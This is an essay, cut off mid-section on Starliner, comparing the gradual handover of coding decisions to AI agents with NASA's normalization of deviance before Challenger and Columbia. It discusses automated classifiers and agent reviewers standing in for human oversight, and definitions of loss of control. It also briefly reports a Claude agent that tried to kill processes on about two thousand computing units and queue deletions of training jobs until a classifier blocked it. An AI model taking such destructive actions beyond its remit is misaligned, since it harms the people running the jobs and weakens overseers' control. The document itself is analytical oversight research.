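# Normalization of deviance and shifting baselines in the gradual handover of decisions to AI

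## Handing decisions to AI systems step by step

Delegation to AI means letting a system make or act on decisions that people used to make. People and institutions rarely do this all at once. They take a step, by accepting that the system may decide more or that humans will check it less, and if nothing bad follows, they take another. Two ideas, normalization of deviance from the study of spaceflight and shifting baselines from fisheries science, describe how a series of such steps can lead people to an arrangement they would have refused to adopt in a single step. Both concern the standard by which people judge a change.

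Software development shows the steps unusually clearly, because programmers have gone through several of them in about three years and the companies that build AI coding tools also use them. *When AI builds itself*, published by the AI developer Anthropic in June 2026, includes a timeline of its engineers' work. Between 2023 and 2025, they used chatbots to produce short pieces of code and copied the output into a text editor. A person decided on every line, because code entered the program only if someone put it there.

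AI agents came next. They use tools to carry out a task in many steps, with little or no human input. Anthropic released a preview of its programming agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The agent could edit whole files and run commands on the user's computer, but under the original default, the user had to approve every file change and every command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* calls this default "purposefully conservative". Users who wanted no interruptions could turn off the checks altogether, using an option with the word "dangerously" in its name.

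In March 2026 Anthropic offered an intermediate option called auto mode, in which a classifier (an automated check) examines each action before it runs and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. Users at first had to choose this mode, but on August 14 it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). New users on those plans then had to opt in to the approval prompts that had previously been the default. In October the company announced that auto mode would also be the default in most of its other Claude apps.

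Agents now also hand hours of work to other agents, and they produce more code than people can comfortably read. Anthropic responded by building reviewers out of agents. Its *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a team of agents that examines nearly every pull request (a proposed change to the code) at the company. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that one pull request on Claude Code itself went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight, and that nobody on the team keeps a complete mental model of the program. Anthropic says humans are still in the loop for reviews and approvals, alongside the agents. Other companies also use agents to review code. Kerner's *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (2026) reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, sponsored by a vendor of AI code review, in which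 47% said their organizations rely on agents to review code that those agents wrote.

### What changes from one step to the next

Delegation varies in four ways: what the system decides, who can veto the decision, how often a person checks, and how hard it is to take the decision back. A step can change one of these without changing the others, so ranking the stages only from less autonomy to more hides many of the differences between them.

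AI systems have gone from deciding how to word a line to deciding how to do a whole task. Anthropic's engineers can now supply a goal without saying how to reach it. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) estimates, from a sample of individual users of its programming agent Codex, that 25.6% had made at least one request worth more than eight hours of human work by May 2026. The estimate is rough because it comes from a language model's reading of the transcripts. A request of that size contains dozens of smaller choices, such as which error to ignore or which old file to delete, that the user may never recognize as choices.

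When users approved each action, they held the whole veto. In auto mode, the classifier holds the veto over single actions, while the user can still stop the session or change the mode. A company's administrators can also disable auto mode for everyone. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, approval of single actions returns to the user. When asked for approval, Claude Code users rejected 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of single actions. Most single actions are harmless, so the low figure does not prove inattention, but it does suggest that the approval stage gave people less control than its rules implied.

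How often a person checks the work is easier to measure. People went from reviewing every line, to reviewing every action, to looking only when something gets blocked or finished. The self-driving company Nuro runs research agents overnight, and its engineers review the finished changes in the morning. By June 2026, the heaviest one percent of daily Codex users inside OpenAI were regularly generating more than sixty hours of agent work a day across parallel agents. At that volume, a person can only sample the work or judge the result.

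Taking a decision back from an AI system may require undoing what the system did, and some actions are much harder to undo than others. Anthropic graded the harm in real sessions on a scale from 0 to 10, on which 0 is a fully reversible action such as overwriting a scratch file, 7 is something like deleting rows from a live database, and 10 is irreversible harm to a whole company, such as leaking all its source code. A broad permission to run commands can cover the entire range. A user who grants it after a hundred harmless commands has evidence about the low end of the scale but very little about the top.

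The other difficulty is in ending the delegation itself, so that people make the decisions again. A user can leave auto mode with a keystroke, but taking back the work is harder. By May 2026 Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025, and the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that lines of code overstate the gain in productivity. Still, engineers who went back to writing everything themselves would give up much of that output, and they would be returning to a program they know less well than they used to. This difficulty can grow for months without anyone changing a setting or approving anything, which makes it the easiest of the four to overlook.

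A step can make a system safer and still reduce oversight, which is people's ability to see what a system does, judge it and stop or correct it. Anthropic found in its own tests that the auto mode classifier stopped far more dangerous commands than human testers did. Before the company introduced automated code review, 16% of pull requests received substantive comments, and afterwards 54% did. On these figures, its engineers had good reason to take both steps. But they also see less of what happens between the request and the result, and they rely on a second AI system for information about it. Whether that is a bad trade-off depends on how well the second system works and whether people could tell if it stopped working.

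### Levels of automation

Engineers had terms for such steps long before language models existed. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of design guidance from the US aviation regulator, defines automation as a device or system independently carrying out a function that a human formerly carried out, which is close to delegation. The best-known way of grading automation goes back to Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a study of how people and computers could share control of remotely operated underwater vehicles.

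Their scale has ten levels. In its most widely quoted wording, the computer offers no help at level 1 and suggests a single course of action at level 4. At level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 the person has a limited time to veto it. At level 7 the computer acts first and informs the person afterwards. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person. The early stages of the software sequence fit the scale quite well. A snippet from a chatbot is around level 4, an approval prompt is at level 5 and auto mode is near level 7. Teams of agents fit badly because the scale assumes one person and one computer, while an agent in a team may report to another agent.

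A single scale of automation also combines different kinds of work. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) therefore separated four functions (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out) and gave each its own level. In code review, an engineer who approves a change after reading an agent's report on it still makes the choice, so automation is low for that function but high for analysis. An organization could truthfully say that a human approves every change even if that person's reasons for approving come almost entirely from machines.

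Parasuraman and his co-authors meant their model to help designers decide which functions to automate and how far. They included the consequences of a wrong decision among the things to weigh when choosing a level, and they stressed that automation changes what people do and does not merely replace them. A designer can use the model to place a system at level 5 one year and level 7 the next, but it doesn't account for how a year at level 5 affects people's willingness to accept level 7.

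### Loss of control

Loss of control is the state in which people can no longer correct a system or take decisions back without unacceptable consequences. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organization Apollo Research, reviewed other definitions and found no consensus. The definitions differ on whether the system must be more intelligent than humans or only sufficiently capable, and on whether the loss may be reversible or must have no clear path back. Some also emphasize oversight rather than control. For example, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* describes AI systems "operating beyond human oversight".

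Stix and colleagues proposed three degrees of loss of control. A deviation causes some harm and is relatively easy to contain. Bounded loss of control causes great damage that people can contain, though perhaps only with great sacrifice. Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction. They ranked scenarios by severity and by persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. The definition based on whether people could bear the losses from taking back control is mostly about persistence. It draws the line somewhere inside the bounded category, because it counts control as lost if people could in principle take it back but would not survive doing so.

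The Apollo taxonomy sorts events and leaves out the gradual disempowerment of humans as too uncertain for its method, but a gradual process is still part of its argument. It argues that economic and strategic pressure will probably give AI systems wider permissions in more important settings, until society reaches a "state of vulnerability", in which systems have enough access and authority to cause a loss of control if something then goes wrong. Society could reach that state without anyone choosing it, through many permissions that were each granted for a sensible reason.

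An accident is a harmful event, and people may still be fully able to correct the system afterward, whereas loss of control is a condition that can last for a long time before any harm reveals it. During one long session inside Anthropic, Claude tried to shut down processes across roughly two thousand computing units and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of chips. The classifier flagged the commands before they ran. If they had run, the accident would have been expensive, but the company's engineers could then have restarted the jobs and narrowed the agent's permissions.

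A deliberate transfer of authority also differs from gradual delegation. A parliament that lets a central bank set interest rates knows what it is giving away, says so in a statute, and can pass another statute to take the power back. If it gave up the power irrevocably, the result would be the same as a loss of control, but somebody with the right to make that choice would have made it. Gradual delegation may involve many real decisions, such as the one to change a default in August 2026, without anyone deciding to give up power irrevocably. The two can overlap when an institution keeps the legal right to take a decision back but no longer has the staff or knowledge to do so.

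By this test, software companies had not lost control of their coding agents at the end of 2026. They could still switch the agents off, though doing so would have slowed their work, which is painful but bearable. It is harder to say whether the people inside such a process could notice that they were losing control while there was still time to act.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, argued that an organization can come to accept departures from its own standard because they have not yet caused disaster. People treat each departure that ends well as evidence for allowing the next, and they believe throughout that they are being careful. If she is right, those approving each step of delegation to AI would have a record of success to point to until a failure occurred.

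The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described how baselines shift over time. Each new group of observers takes the state it first met as normal and measures change from there, so a long decline looks short to everyone. Something similar can happen within one person's memory. In a conversation on Simon Willison's weblog, an Anthropic engineer remarked on "how much amnesia we have". Auto mode felt to him as if it had always been there, and he could not remember pressing the key to allow an action, though auto mode was less than a year old. An engineer who joined after it became the default may never have worked with approval prompts.

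## Normalization of deviance: how NASA came to accept damaged seals

Two solid-fuel boosters helped lift the space shuttle off the ground. Each was a stack of steel segments, and at every joint two rubber O-rings, just over a quarter of an inch thick, had to stop burning gas from escaping. On January 28, 1986, the seals in one joint of Challenger's right booster failed. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, and all seven people on board died. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), better known as the Rogers Commission after its chairman, William Rogers, traced the seal problem back to 1977 and published enough of the paperwork for readers to follow how NASA's standard changed.

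### The seals and the first damage

In each joint, a steel tongue on one segment fitted into a U-shaped groove on the next, and a layer of putty shielded the rubber O-rings from the heat. At ignition, the rising pressure was supposed to drive the putty inward, compress the air behind it and push the primary O-ring into the gap between the metal surfaces. If the primary ring leaked, a secondary ring behind it would seal the joint. Neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, expected hot gas to touch either ring.

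Tests cast doubt on this design before the shuttle flew. In 1977, engineers filled a booster case with water at about one and a half times its working pressure and found that the joint bent open, although Thiokol had calculated that it would close. A wider gap could leave the secondary ring with nothing to press against. That October, Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable. Thiokol disputed how far the joint opened, and Marshall and Thiokol had not finished the test meant to settle the question when Challenger was lost.

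The first damage in flight came on the second mission, in November 1981. Hot gas eroded a primary ring to a depth of 0.053 inches (1.3 millimetres), the deepest such damage found in a joint between segments on any recovered booster. Marshall did not mention the erosion at the top-level review for the next flight or enter it in its problem-tracking system. In December 1982, after further tests, Marshall reclassified the joint as one without a dependable backup. NASA's rules required a backup, so headquarters signed a formal waiver in March 1983, less than a week before the next launch. Several managers later testified that they had still expected the secondary ring to work in all but the worst cases.

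Erosion became common in 1984, partly because of a safety check. Before launch, technicians pumped air between the rings to see whether they held. Putty could hide a faulty ring at low pressure, so NASA raised the test pressure in stages from 50 to 200 pounds per square inch. The higher pressure also blew holes in the putty, and these holes focused the hot gas into jets. Only one of the first nine flights had damage in a joint between segments, but more than half of the flights after the increase did. NASA and Thiokol knew about this side effect but kept the higher pressure because they wanted to be sure every ring could seal.

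After a flight in February 1984 returned with two eroded primary rings, Thiokol calculated that a jet of gas could remove at most 0.090 inches from a ring. In a laboratory test, a ring with 0.095 inches cut away, about 5% more than the predicted maximum, had held at about three times the pressure inside a firing booster. NASA's reviewers cleared the next flight on this basis, "accepting possibility of some O-ring gas impingement".

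### From the cold launch to the last one

On January 24, 1985, a shuttle took off with its O-rings at 53°F (12°C), the coldest so far. For the first time, hot gas got past a primary ring between segments, and heat reached a secondary ring. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, testified that the gas had turned the grease between the rings as black as coal. Thiokol told Marshall that cold had made such a leak more likely and that the next flight might behave the same way, but called the condition "not desirable but is acceptable". Thiokol's 18-page analysis had been reduced to a single page by the time it reached the top-level review, and that page did not mention temperature.

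A flight in April 1985 did worse damage. When Thiokol took apart the joint between one booster and its nozzle that June, it found that the primary ring had never sealed. Gas had eroded the primary ring by 0.171 inches, nearly twice the supposed maximum of 0.090, and the secondary ring by 0.032 inches. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, reasoned that the maximum applied only to a ring that sealed, and that a weak leak check had let a faulty one through. NASA responded by testing the nozzle joints at 200 pounds per square inch as well, although higher pressure made more holes in the putty. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, later suggested to Mulloy that because the analysis of the nozzle joint had been so wrong, he should have doubted the analysis of the other joints too.

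In July 1985, Mulloy placed a launch constraint on the boosters, which required managers to address the seal problem before each flight. He then waived it for six flights in a row and, by his own account, for Challenger's as well. A Marshall director wanted to close problems that had been open for more than six months, and Thiokol proposed closing this one while its engineers were still looking for a solution. Asked why, Thiokol's Brian Russell replied, "Because I was asked to do it." Mulloy rejected the proposal, but five days before Challenger's launch, staff mistakenly recorded the problem as closed.

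Thiokol had also tested how quickly the rubber ring sprang back when the metal moved away from it. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test. In August 1985, managers from Thiokol and Marshall briefed NASA headquarters on the whole history of erosion. They recommended faster work on a solution and concluded that it was safe to keep flying.

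The forecast for Challenger's launch was about 26°F (−3°C). According to the Commission, Thiokol's engineers recommended in a teleconference on January 27 that NASA wait until the rings were at 53°F or above. George Hardy of Marshall said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch criterion the night before a flight, after 24 successful flights without it. When NASA asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he could not, and someone pointed out that soot had also passed a ring on a flight at 75°F.

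Thiokol's managers left the call to talk among themselves for about half an hour. One of them, Jerry Mason, asked Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The company then recommended launching. Lund testified that Thiokol had always had to prove to Marshall that it was ready to fly, but that night its staff found themselves trying to prove that the booster would fail.

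The people on the call compared temperatures only for flights with damage, which showed no clear pattern. When the Commission included the undamaged flights, it counted three incidents in 20 flights at 66°F or above, and damage on all four flights at 63°F or below. Challenger's O-rings were at about 31°F at launch.

### How the standard moved

Vaughan's book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) describes a five-step sequence that NASA repeated throughout this history. A flight produced a signal of potential danger, officials formally acknowledged it, engineers reviewed the evidence, officials formally accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. Vaughan (2004) explains in *Theorizing disaster* that the first decision to accept a risk set a numerical standard, and a successful mission then made that standard a precedent.

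The damage of February 1984 went through the whole sequence in about two months. Thiokol filed a problem report, calculated the 0.090-inch maximum and compared it with the laboratory test. Reviewers accepted the risk on March 30, and the shuttle flew on April 6. It also came back with an eroded ring, but after the calculation people expected some erosion and no longer treated it as a departure from the design unless it exceeded the limit.

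NASA soon applied the precedent to a different kind of damage. The single page that reached top management after the cold launch of January 1985 cited the March 1984 review as part of the justification for flying again. That review concerned jets of gas striking a ring that had already sealed, whereas in the cold, gas had passed a ring before it sealed. In the hearings, commissioner Robert Hotz suggested to Mulloy that NASA's criteria for flight had risen as its experience of erosion grew. Mulloy agreed that they had for the nozzle joint whose primary ring never sealed.

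Even the engineers who opposed the last launch based their limit on past flights. They chose 53°F because it was the coldest temperature at which a shuttle had flown, even though the leak on that flight had alarmed Boisjoly more than any other. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, instead cited the range for which he understood Thiokol had qualified the motor, 40 to 90°F, and could not see how NASA could accept a launch below it. Mulloy replied that the range applied to the average temperature of the propellant, which was 55°F.

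### Why the process continued

Vaughan explains the process with three concepts. The first, the production of culture, is how the people working on the boosters built a shared belief, one decision at a time, that the damage was acceptable. They based each decision on engineering analysis and on the flights that had gone well, so the belief seemed to them technically well supported.

The culture of production is the wider setting that made compromises between safety, cost and schedule seem normal. The White House and Congress had cut the shuttle's budget from the start, and NASA sped up its launches to keep its funding. Engineers also learn in training and at work to expect limited money and tight deadlines. One booster manager told Vaughan that he had spent far more time on parachute problems than on the joints. A failed parachute meant losing an expensive booster at sea, but eroded O-rings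 had no serious economic consequences.

Structural secrecy is the way an organization's division of labour and hierarchy can hide how serious a problem is, even when no one is concealing it. At NASA, the lowest level of review before a flight involved a full day of argument over thick packages of charts. By the top level, this had been reduced to two pages and ten minutes, without the doubts and contradictory data. Outside safety regulators inspected only occasionally and relied on NASA's engineers to tell them which problems were serious.

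The warnings were also easy to discount. Vaughan calls signals mixed when damage was followed by a repair and then several clean flights. Signals were weak when the damage seemed to come from something unlikely to recur. For example, Thiokol described the cold spell of January 1985 as the worst temperature change in Florida's history. Signals became routine when damage was so frequent that it no longer stood out, as in 1985, when eight of the nine flights returned with some sign of heat or damage at a seal. Vaughan's *System Effects* adds that every mission produced anomalies in many parts of the vehicle, so having anomalies was normal.

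### Mistake or misconduct

Vaughan began her research looking for a case of misconduct. She examined three of the most controversial decisions that the Commission had called rule violations and found that all three followed NASA's rules. A procedure written before the first launch required the words "acceptable risk", which had astonished Feynman when he found them on the booster charts, and the same words appeared on charts for other parts of the shuttle. A waiver was a signed document that allowed an exception to a rule after an extra review. The engineers who opposed the last launch had prepared earlier analyses that supported flying.

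She concluded that the disaster resulted from conformity. At each step, NASA's staff thought they were doing what careful engineers should do. Outsiders could see the deviance in "normalization of deviance", but insiders saw it only after the accident. This is the part of her argument that people most often miss when they repeat the phrase.

According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, the Commission believed that managers knew or should have known that the joints were hazardous and failed to prevent a predictable accident. The Commission criticized Marshall for trying to keep serious problems to itself, and it concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed their recommendation to accommodate a major customer. Vaughan replies that having only three months and knowing the outcome distorted the Commission's choice of evidence. Of the 15 working engineers on the teleconference,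 the Commission called the seven who opposed the launch to testify and none of those who favoured it.

Vaughan's account of the waivers and the official vocabulary is persuasive, but her claim that nobody broke the rules goes too far. NASA required Marshall to report launch constraints to the next level of management, and the Commission found that those managers apparently did not know about the one on the seals. A 1980 Marshall letter said that a constraint should stand until staff had resolved the problem or had enough reason to conclude it would not occur on the flight. Mulloy testified that he checked whether the damage was within NASA's experience and whether earlier analysis still held, which is a much easier test to pass. Even so, this change in what a constraint meant fits Vaughan's theory well.

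The engineers also agreed less than Vaughan suggests. She argues that when Boisjoly warned of "catastrophe" in July 1985, he was using an official category that applied to more than 700 shuttle parts. But his memo also described an "honest and very real fear" of losing a flight. In October his colleague Robert Ebeling opened a report on the seals with the word "HELP!", and he came to believe that Thiokol should stop shipping motors. He testified that he said so to other members of the seal team, but "not to the right people". When Vaughan sent her manuscript to the people she had interviewed, only Boisjoly objected to her interpretation, complaining that she made them sound like puppets.

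In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, the physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, compared NASA's reasoning to Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next. He especially criticized the claim that the O-rings had a safety factor of three because erosion had reached only a third of the depth at which a ring failed in a test. If a new bridge carries its expected load but a beam cracks a third of the way through, he wrote, the bridge has no safety factor, because the design did not allow for cracks.

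Vaughan rejects the comparison with Russian roulette because NASA's engineers relied on analysis as well as past success. Another difference is that someone playing Russian roulette knows the gun is loaded. Yet Feynman wrote that officials had "fooled themselves" into thinking they understood the erosion, which is quite close to her view. He examined the engineers' analysis and found it poor. The formula for erosion was a curve fitted to data on a similar material, and some of the data points were twice as high as the curve. The engineers could sincerely believe in this analysis even if it was not good enough to justify a launch.

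### Related theories of drift

People often treat Vaughan's idea as interchangeable with other writers' accounts of how organizations move slowly towards disaster. The British sociologist Barry Turner, in *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), described an incubation period before a disaster, when events that contradict people's beliefs about danger build up because nobody notices or understands them. NASA's staff noticed the erosion, measured it and discussed it for years. Normalization of deviance is therefore one way a disaster can incubate, and it can happen in an organization that pays close attention to its problems.

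In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen modelled what pushes organizations towards danger. He pictured work as taking place inside three boundaries, which separate it from economic failure, an unacceptable workload and unsafe operation. Managers push for efficiency and workers look for easier ways to do the job, so both tend to move practice towards the boundary of safe operation. The model explains why practice moves in that direction better than it explains how people come to judge each move as safe.

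In *Friendly Fire* (2000), Scott Snook studied how American fighter jets shot down two American army helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994, killing 26 people. He used the term "practical drift" for the slow departure of local practice from written procedures. Different units had adapted the procedures to suit their own work, and the mismatches proved fatal when those units had to coordinate. The written rules in Snook's case stayed the same as practice changed, whereas NASA officials formally revised what they would accept, so their paperwork largely kept up with their practice.

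Sidney Dekker's *Drift into Failure* (2011) applies the idea to whole complex systems. One of his examples is Alaska Airlines Flight 261, which crashed in 2000 after a screw that controlled its tail wore out. Over the years, the airline had lengthened the interval between lubrications from a few hundred flight hours to about 2,500, and the regulator had accepted this. Dekker emphasizes that many small, locally sensible decisions by different organizations can interact to produce a failure that none of them foresaw. Vaughan's concept is narrower because it applies only when an organization reclassifies departures from its own standard as acceptable.

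### Does the label depend on hindsight?

If Challenger had landed safely and engineers had later redesigned the joint, people might describe the same decisions as sensible learning from experience. Organizations often find that their original standards were too strict, and Vaughan herself writes that the gradual acceptance of anomalies is part of all change. An investigator who starts from a disaster can nearly always find earlier compromises that seem to lead up to it, while similar compromises on parts that never failed get much less attention.

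It takes no hindsight to identify a departure from a written standard, or to ask whether engineers understand its cause. NASA had written its standards down in advance. The design did not allow for any erosion of the seals, and the program's 1977 requirements called for a backup. People could see in 1984 that the shuttle no longer met these standards, and some objected. In March of that year George Morefield, chief engineer at another booster contractor, told Mulloy that the Titan rocket had flown more than a thousand similar joints without a failure, and that he thought the shuttle's joint was more likely to fail.

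Feynman found the same pattern in the shuttle's main engines. The certification rule originally required two sample engines to run without failure for twice the time that NASA wanted to certify. When cracks appeared in turbine blades, NASA set the limit at 1,375 seconds at full power, even though inspectors had already found a crack after that much running time. Officials then argued that only a completely broken blade counted as a failure. All three main engines worked perfectly on Challenger's last flight, so the outcome cannot have biased Feynman's description of how the rule had weakened. The case suggests that an organization can normalize deviance without a disaster following, at least for a time. Engineers who find that a standard has moved still have to work out how dangerous the new one is.

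### How popular use has stretched the term

Many people now use "normalization of deviance" for any bad habit a group tolerates, such as hospital staff not washing their hands. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, published for the fortieth anniversary, defines it as the way departures from norms, in this case "safety protocols", become ingrained. A reader could easily conclude from this definition alone that NASA staff ignored the rules, but the article also explains that NASA consistently followed its decision-making structure. PSNet, a patient safety website, is closer to Vaughan's meaning when it describes people interpreting warnings as consistent with what they already believe.

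Vaughan thinks her concept helps to explain misconduct, because people can stop seeing the harm in actions that everyone around them accepts. But applying it to ordinary rule-breaking is risky, because the two problems need different remedies. A company can enforce its policy when a programmer violates it by turning off an AI agent's permission checks. The company's position is much closer to NASA's if it approves each reduction in checking itself, after a review and a run of good results. Stricter enforcement would not help in that case, because everyone is already following the rules.

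## Whether knowing about normalization of deviance prevents it: Columbia and later NASA cases

People who delegate decisions to AI today can read about Challenger first. NASA's later history is the best available test of whether organizations that understand normalization of deviance can avoid it. In 2003 the agency lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after years of accepting a different kind of damage. The investigators adopted Vaughan's term and explained it to NASA at length, so the agency's later close calls give some idea of how much that helped.

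### How foam became a maintenance problem

The shuttle's external tank held propellants as cold as −423°F (−253°C), and a layer of insulating foam kept ice from forming on it. During launch, pieces of foam broke off and hit the orbiter, the part of the shuttle that carried the crew. Parts of the orbiter's heat shield were so delicate that a thumbnail could mark them. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) quotes a design requirement that no debris come off the critical part of the tank, apart from normal wear caused by heat. On Columbia's first flight, in 1981, debris did so much damage that NASA had to replace more than 300 heat shield tiles. Engineers said they would have had a hard time clearing the flight if they had known this would happen.

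Some of the largest pieces came from the left bipod ramp, a wedge of foam, shaped by hand, near the struts that joined the tank to the orbiter. When a 19-by-12-inch piece came off in 1983, NASA recorded an in-flight anomaly, which meant that a particular part of NASA had to solve the problem or prove it harmless before the next launch. Staff closed the anomaly after repairing the tiles, and their paperwork did not mention correcting the cause.

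Over the next decade NASA changed the terms it used for foam loss. In 1990 reviewers first called foam damage a "turnaround" issue, meaning repair work between flights. In 1992, after the largest area of tile damage in the shuttle's history, one NASA office called foam loss an accepted risk, while the tank project said it was not a safety issue at all. Under NASA's definitions an accepted risk was still a threat, so these were different claims, but managers came to confuse them. By 1993 staff were closing anomalies on the grounds that foam loss was "in-family", which meant that NASA had seen the problem before, analyzed it and understood it. The Board found large gaps in both the analysis and the understanding.

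Atlantis also had two near misses. In 1988 debris from a booster knocked off a tile, and the shuttle's commander thought hot gas might have burned through the hull if a thick aluminum plate had not happened to be underneath. In 1992 something gouged the front edge of the shuttle's wing. NASA closed that anomaly as unexplained, with orbital debris as the most likely cause.

In October 2002 a chunk of foam about a foot long came off the bipod ramp and gouged one of the boosters. NASA's photo analysts recommended recording the loss as an anomaly, as the agency had done for every earlier bipod loss it knew about. Managers instead gave it the lower status of an "action" and asked the tank project to find the cause. The answer was due after the next launch, and the deadline later slipped until after Columbia's flight too.

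At the review for the next launch, the tank project's manager argued that foam had not caused dangerous damage in 112 flights. He also claimed, wrongly, that the ramp's design had not changed. The reviewers cleared the flight. The documents from Columbia's own review do not mention the October strike, because NASA's rules did not require reviewers to discuss an open action.

Production pressure probably influenced these decisions. NASA was trying to restore its credibility with the White House and Congress by launching a section of the space station on February 19, 2004. Headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to that date. Delaying the November flight would have put that date at risk and kept a station crew in orbit beyond its 180-day limit.

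### Columbia's last flight

Columbia took off on January 16, 2003. About 82 seconds later, foam from the same ramp hit its left wing, and analysts spotted the strike on film the next day. Engineers estimated the damage with a model called Crater, which predicted a hole deeper than the tiles were thick. They discounted this result because Crater usually overestimated damage, although NASA had designed it for much smaller debris.

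The engineers wanted pictures of the wing, and the Board counted three requests to get them from outside NASA and eight missed opportunities to find out more. The Defense Department had started to look for suitable equipment, but on the seventh day of the flight Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, had the search stopped. A week later a senior official at headquarters accepted an offer of military images, but only at low priority, and nobody took any. On February 1, hot gas entered the damaged wing during reentry. Columbia broke up, and all seven people on board died.

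During the flight, Ham reread the argument NASA had used to clear the previous mission and wrote in an email, "Rationale was lousy then and still is". But she was mainly worried about whether NASA could justify the next launch. The engineers, like those at Thiokol in 1986, had to prove the shuttle was unsafe before managers would act.

### How strong a test Columbia was

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA had not fixed the institutional causes of Challenger. It found that by 2003 schedule pressure, a silent safety program and too little concern about unexpected damage "had returned to NASA". NASA had never fully carried out some of the reforms recommended after Challenger. The Rogers Commission had called for a headquarters safety office with direct authority over safety throughout the agency, but NASA created the office without that authority, and safety staff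 still depended on the shuttle program for much of their funding.

This is weaker evidence against the value of knowing Vaughan's theory than it first appears. NASA was already calling foam loss "in-family" three years before her book came out in 1996. *NASA Revisited* (Vaughan, 2006) reports that organizations of many kinds then asked for her advice, but that, as she told the Board at a public hearing, "NASA never called." NASA did have the Commission's report and Feynman's criticism from 1986, yet its staff failed to notice that they were reasoning about foam in the way he had criticized.

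One reason may be that tile damage never looked like a deviation to many of them. Vaughan points out that NASA expected the space environment to cause some tile damage and had classed it as a maintenance problem before the shuttle flew. An organization can evidently respond well to one problem while normalizing another. Vaughan also reports that the Board's investigators found that NASA had halted launches in the same years to fix other technical problems. In the summer of 2002, months before managers downgraded the foam strike, NASA grounded the whole fleet because of technical problems found during maintenance.

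After Vaughan testified, a NASA associate administrator phoned her and spent two hours denying any similarity between the accidents. After the Board published its report, he admitted he had been wrong, and NASA made her book required reading at staff retreats and workshops. But this did not guarantee that administrators understood her argument. At a dinner at headquarters, two of them told her that the engineers who had raised concerns before each accident had similar personalities, and asked why NASA could not solve the problem by replacing such people.

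She suggested placing sociologists and anthropologists throughout the agency to report on its culture, and replacing them each year before they came to see it as normal. The manager of the space station program liked the idea, and she wrote a proposal in January 2004. He dropped the plan in February, worried that its findings might conflict with those of a larger culture study by a contractor. NASA had given bidders for that study about a month to apply, over Christmas, and wanted data on cultural change within six months so that the shuttle could return to flight.

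### What happened once NASA knew the term

After foam from a ramp fatally damaged Columbia, NASA removed that ramp, added many more cameras and gave crews a way to inspect the heat shield in orbit. When Discovery made the first flight after the accident, in July 2005, the cameras showed a piece of foam weighing almost a pound coming off a different ramp, though it missed the orbiter. NASA had considered removing that ramp before the flight but decided to leave it on, so the agency had again accepted a known source of debris.

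This time, though, managers grounded the fleet and removed the ramp. Before the next launch, in 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety formally recorded their objections to the flight because of foam on other parts of the tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, reasoning that the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. Griffin still chose to fly with a known fault, but he had heard the objections and had a plan in case he was wrong. The shuttle flew 22 times after Columbia without losing another crew, though that alone does not show that standards held.

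The clearest failure after Columbia involved a spacesuit. On July 16, 2013, the Italian astronaut Luca Parmitano was working outside the space station when water began to fill his helmet. NASA's *10 Years Ago* (2023) reports that there had been a warning a week earlier, when his helmet contained about half a liter of water at the end of his previous spacewalk. The team blamed a leaking drink bag, although bags of that type had never leaked, and replaced it without investigating.

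Thirty-eight minutes into the second spacewalk, the suit's carbon dioxide sensor failed. Moisture had caused similar failures before, but always near the end of a six-hour spacewalk. Controllers told the astronaut to carry on. Six minutes later he reported water on the back of his head, and Mission Control took another 23 minutes to end the spacewalk. By then the water was spreading, and on the way back it covered his eyes, ears and nose. He used his tether to feel his way to the airlock in the dark. About 1.5 liters had leaked from the suit's cooling system because debris had blocked small holes in a pump.

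NASA calls the reaction to the failed sensor normalization of deviance, and the label fits because people had come to expect a fault and no longer asked what caused it, even when it appeared at an unusual time. Blaming the drink bag was closer to an ordinary misdiagnosis, but NASA's investigators found familiar reasons why nobody checked that explanation. Engineers hesitated to take astronauts' time away from research, staff thought formal investigations were slow and expensive, and small amounts of water from sweat or condensation had come to seem normal. NASA clearly learned from the near miss, since it postponed its planned spacewalks and made hundreds of changes to its procedures. But the team had not investigated the first leak, despite ten years of official warnings about this pattern.

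### Starliner

NASA faced another test in June 2024, when Boeing's Starliner capsule carried Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams to the space station on its first flight with a crew. As Starliner approached the station, five thrusters failed and it could no longer move forward. Controllers and the crew got four working again, and Starliner docked.

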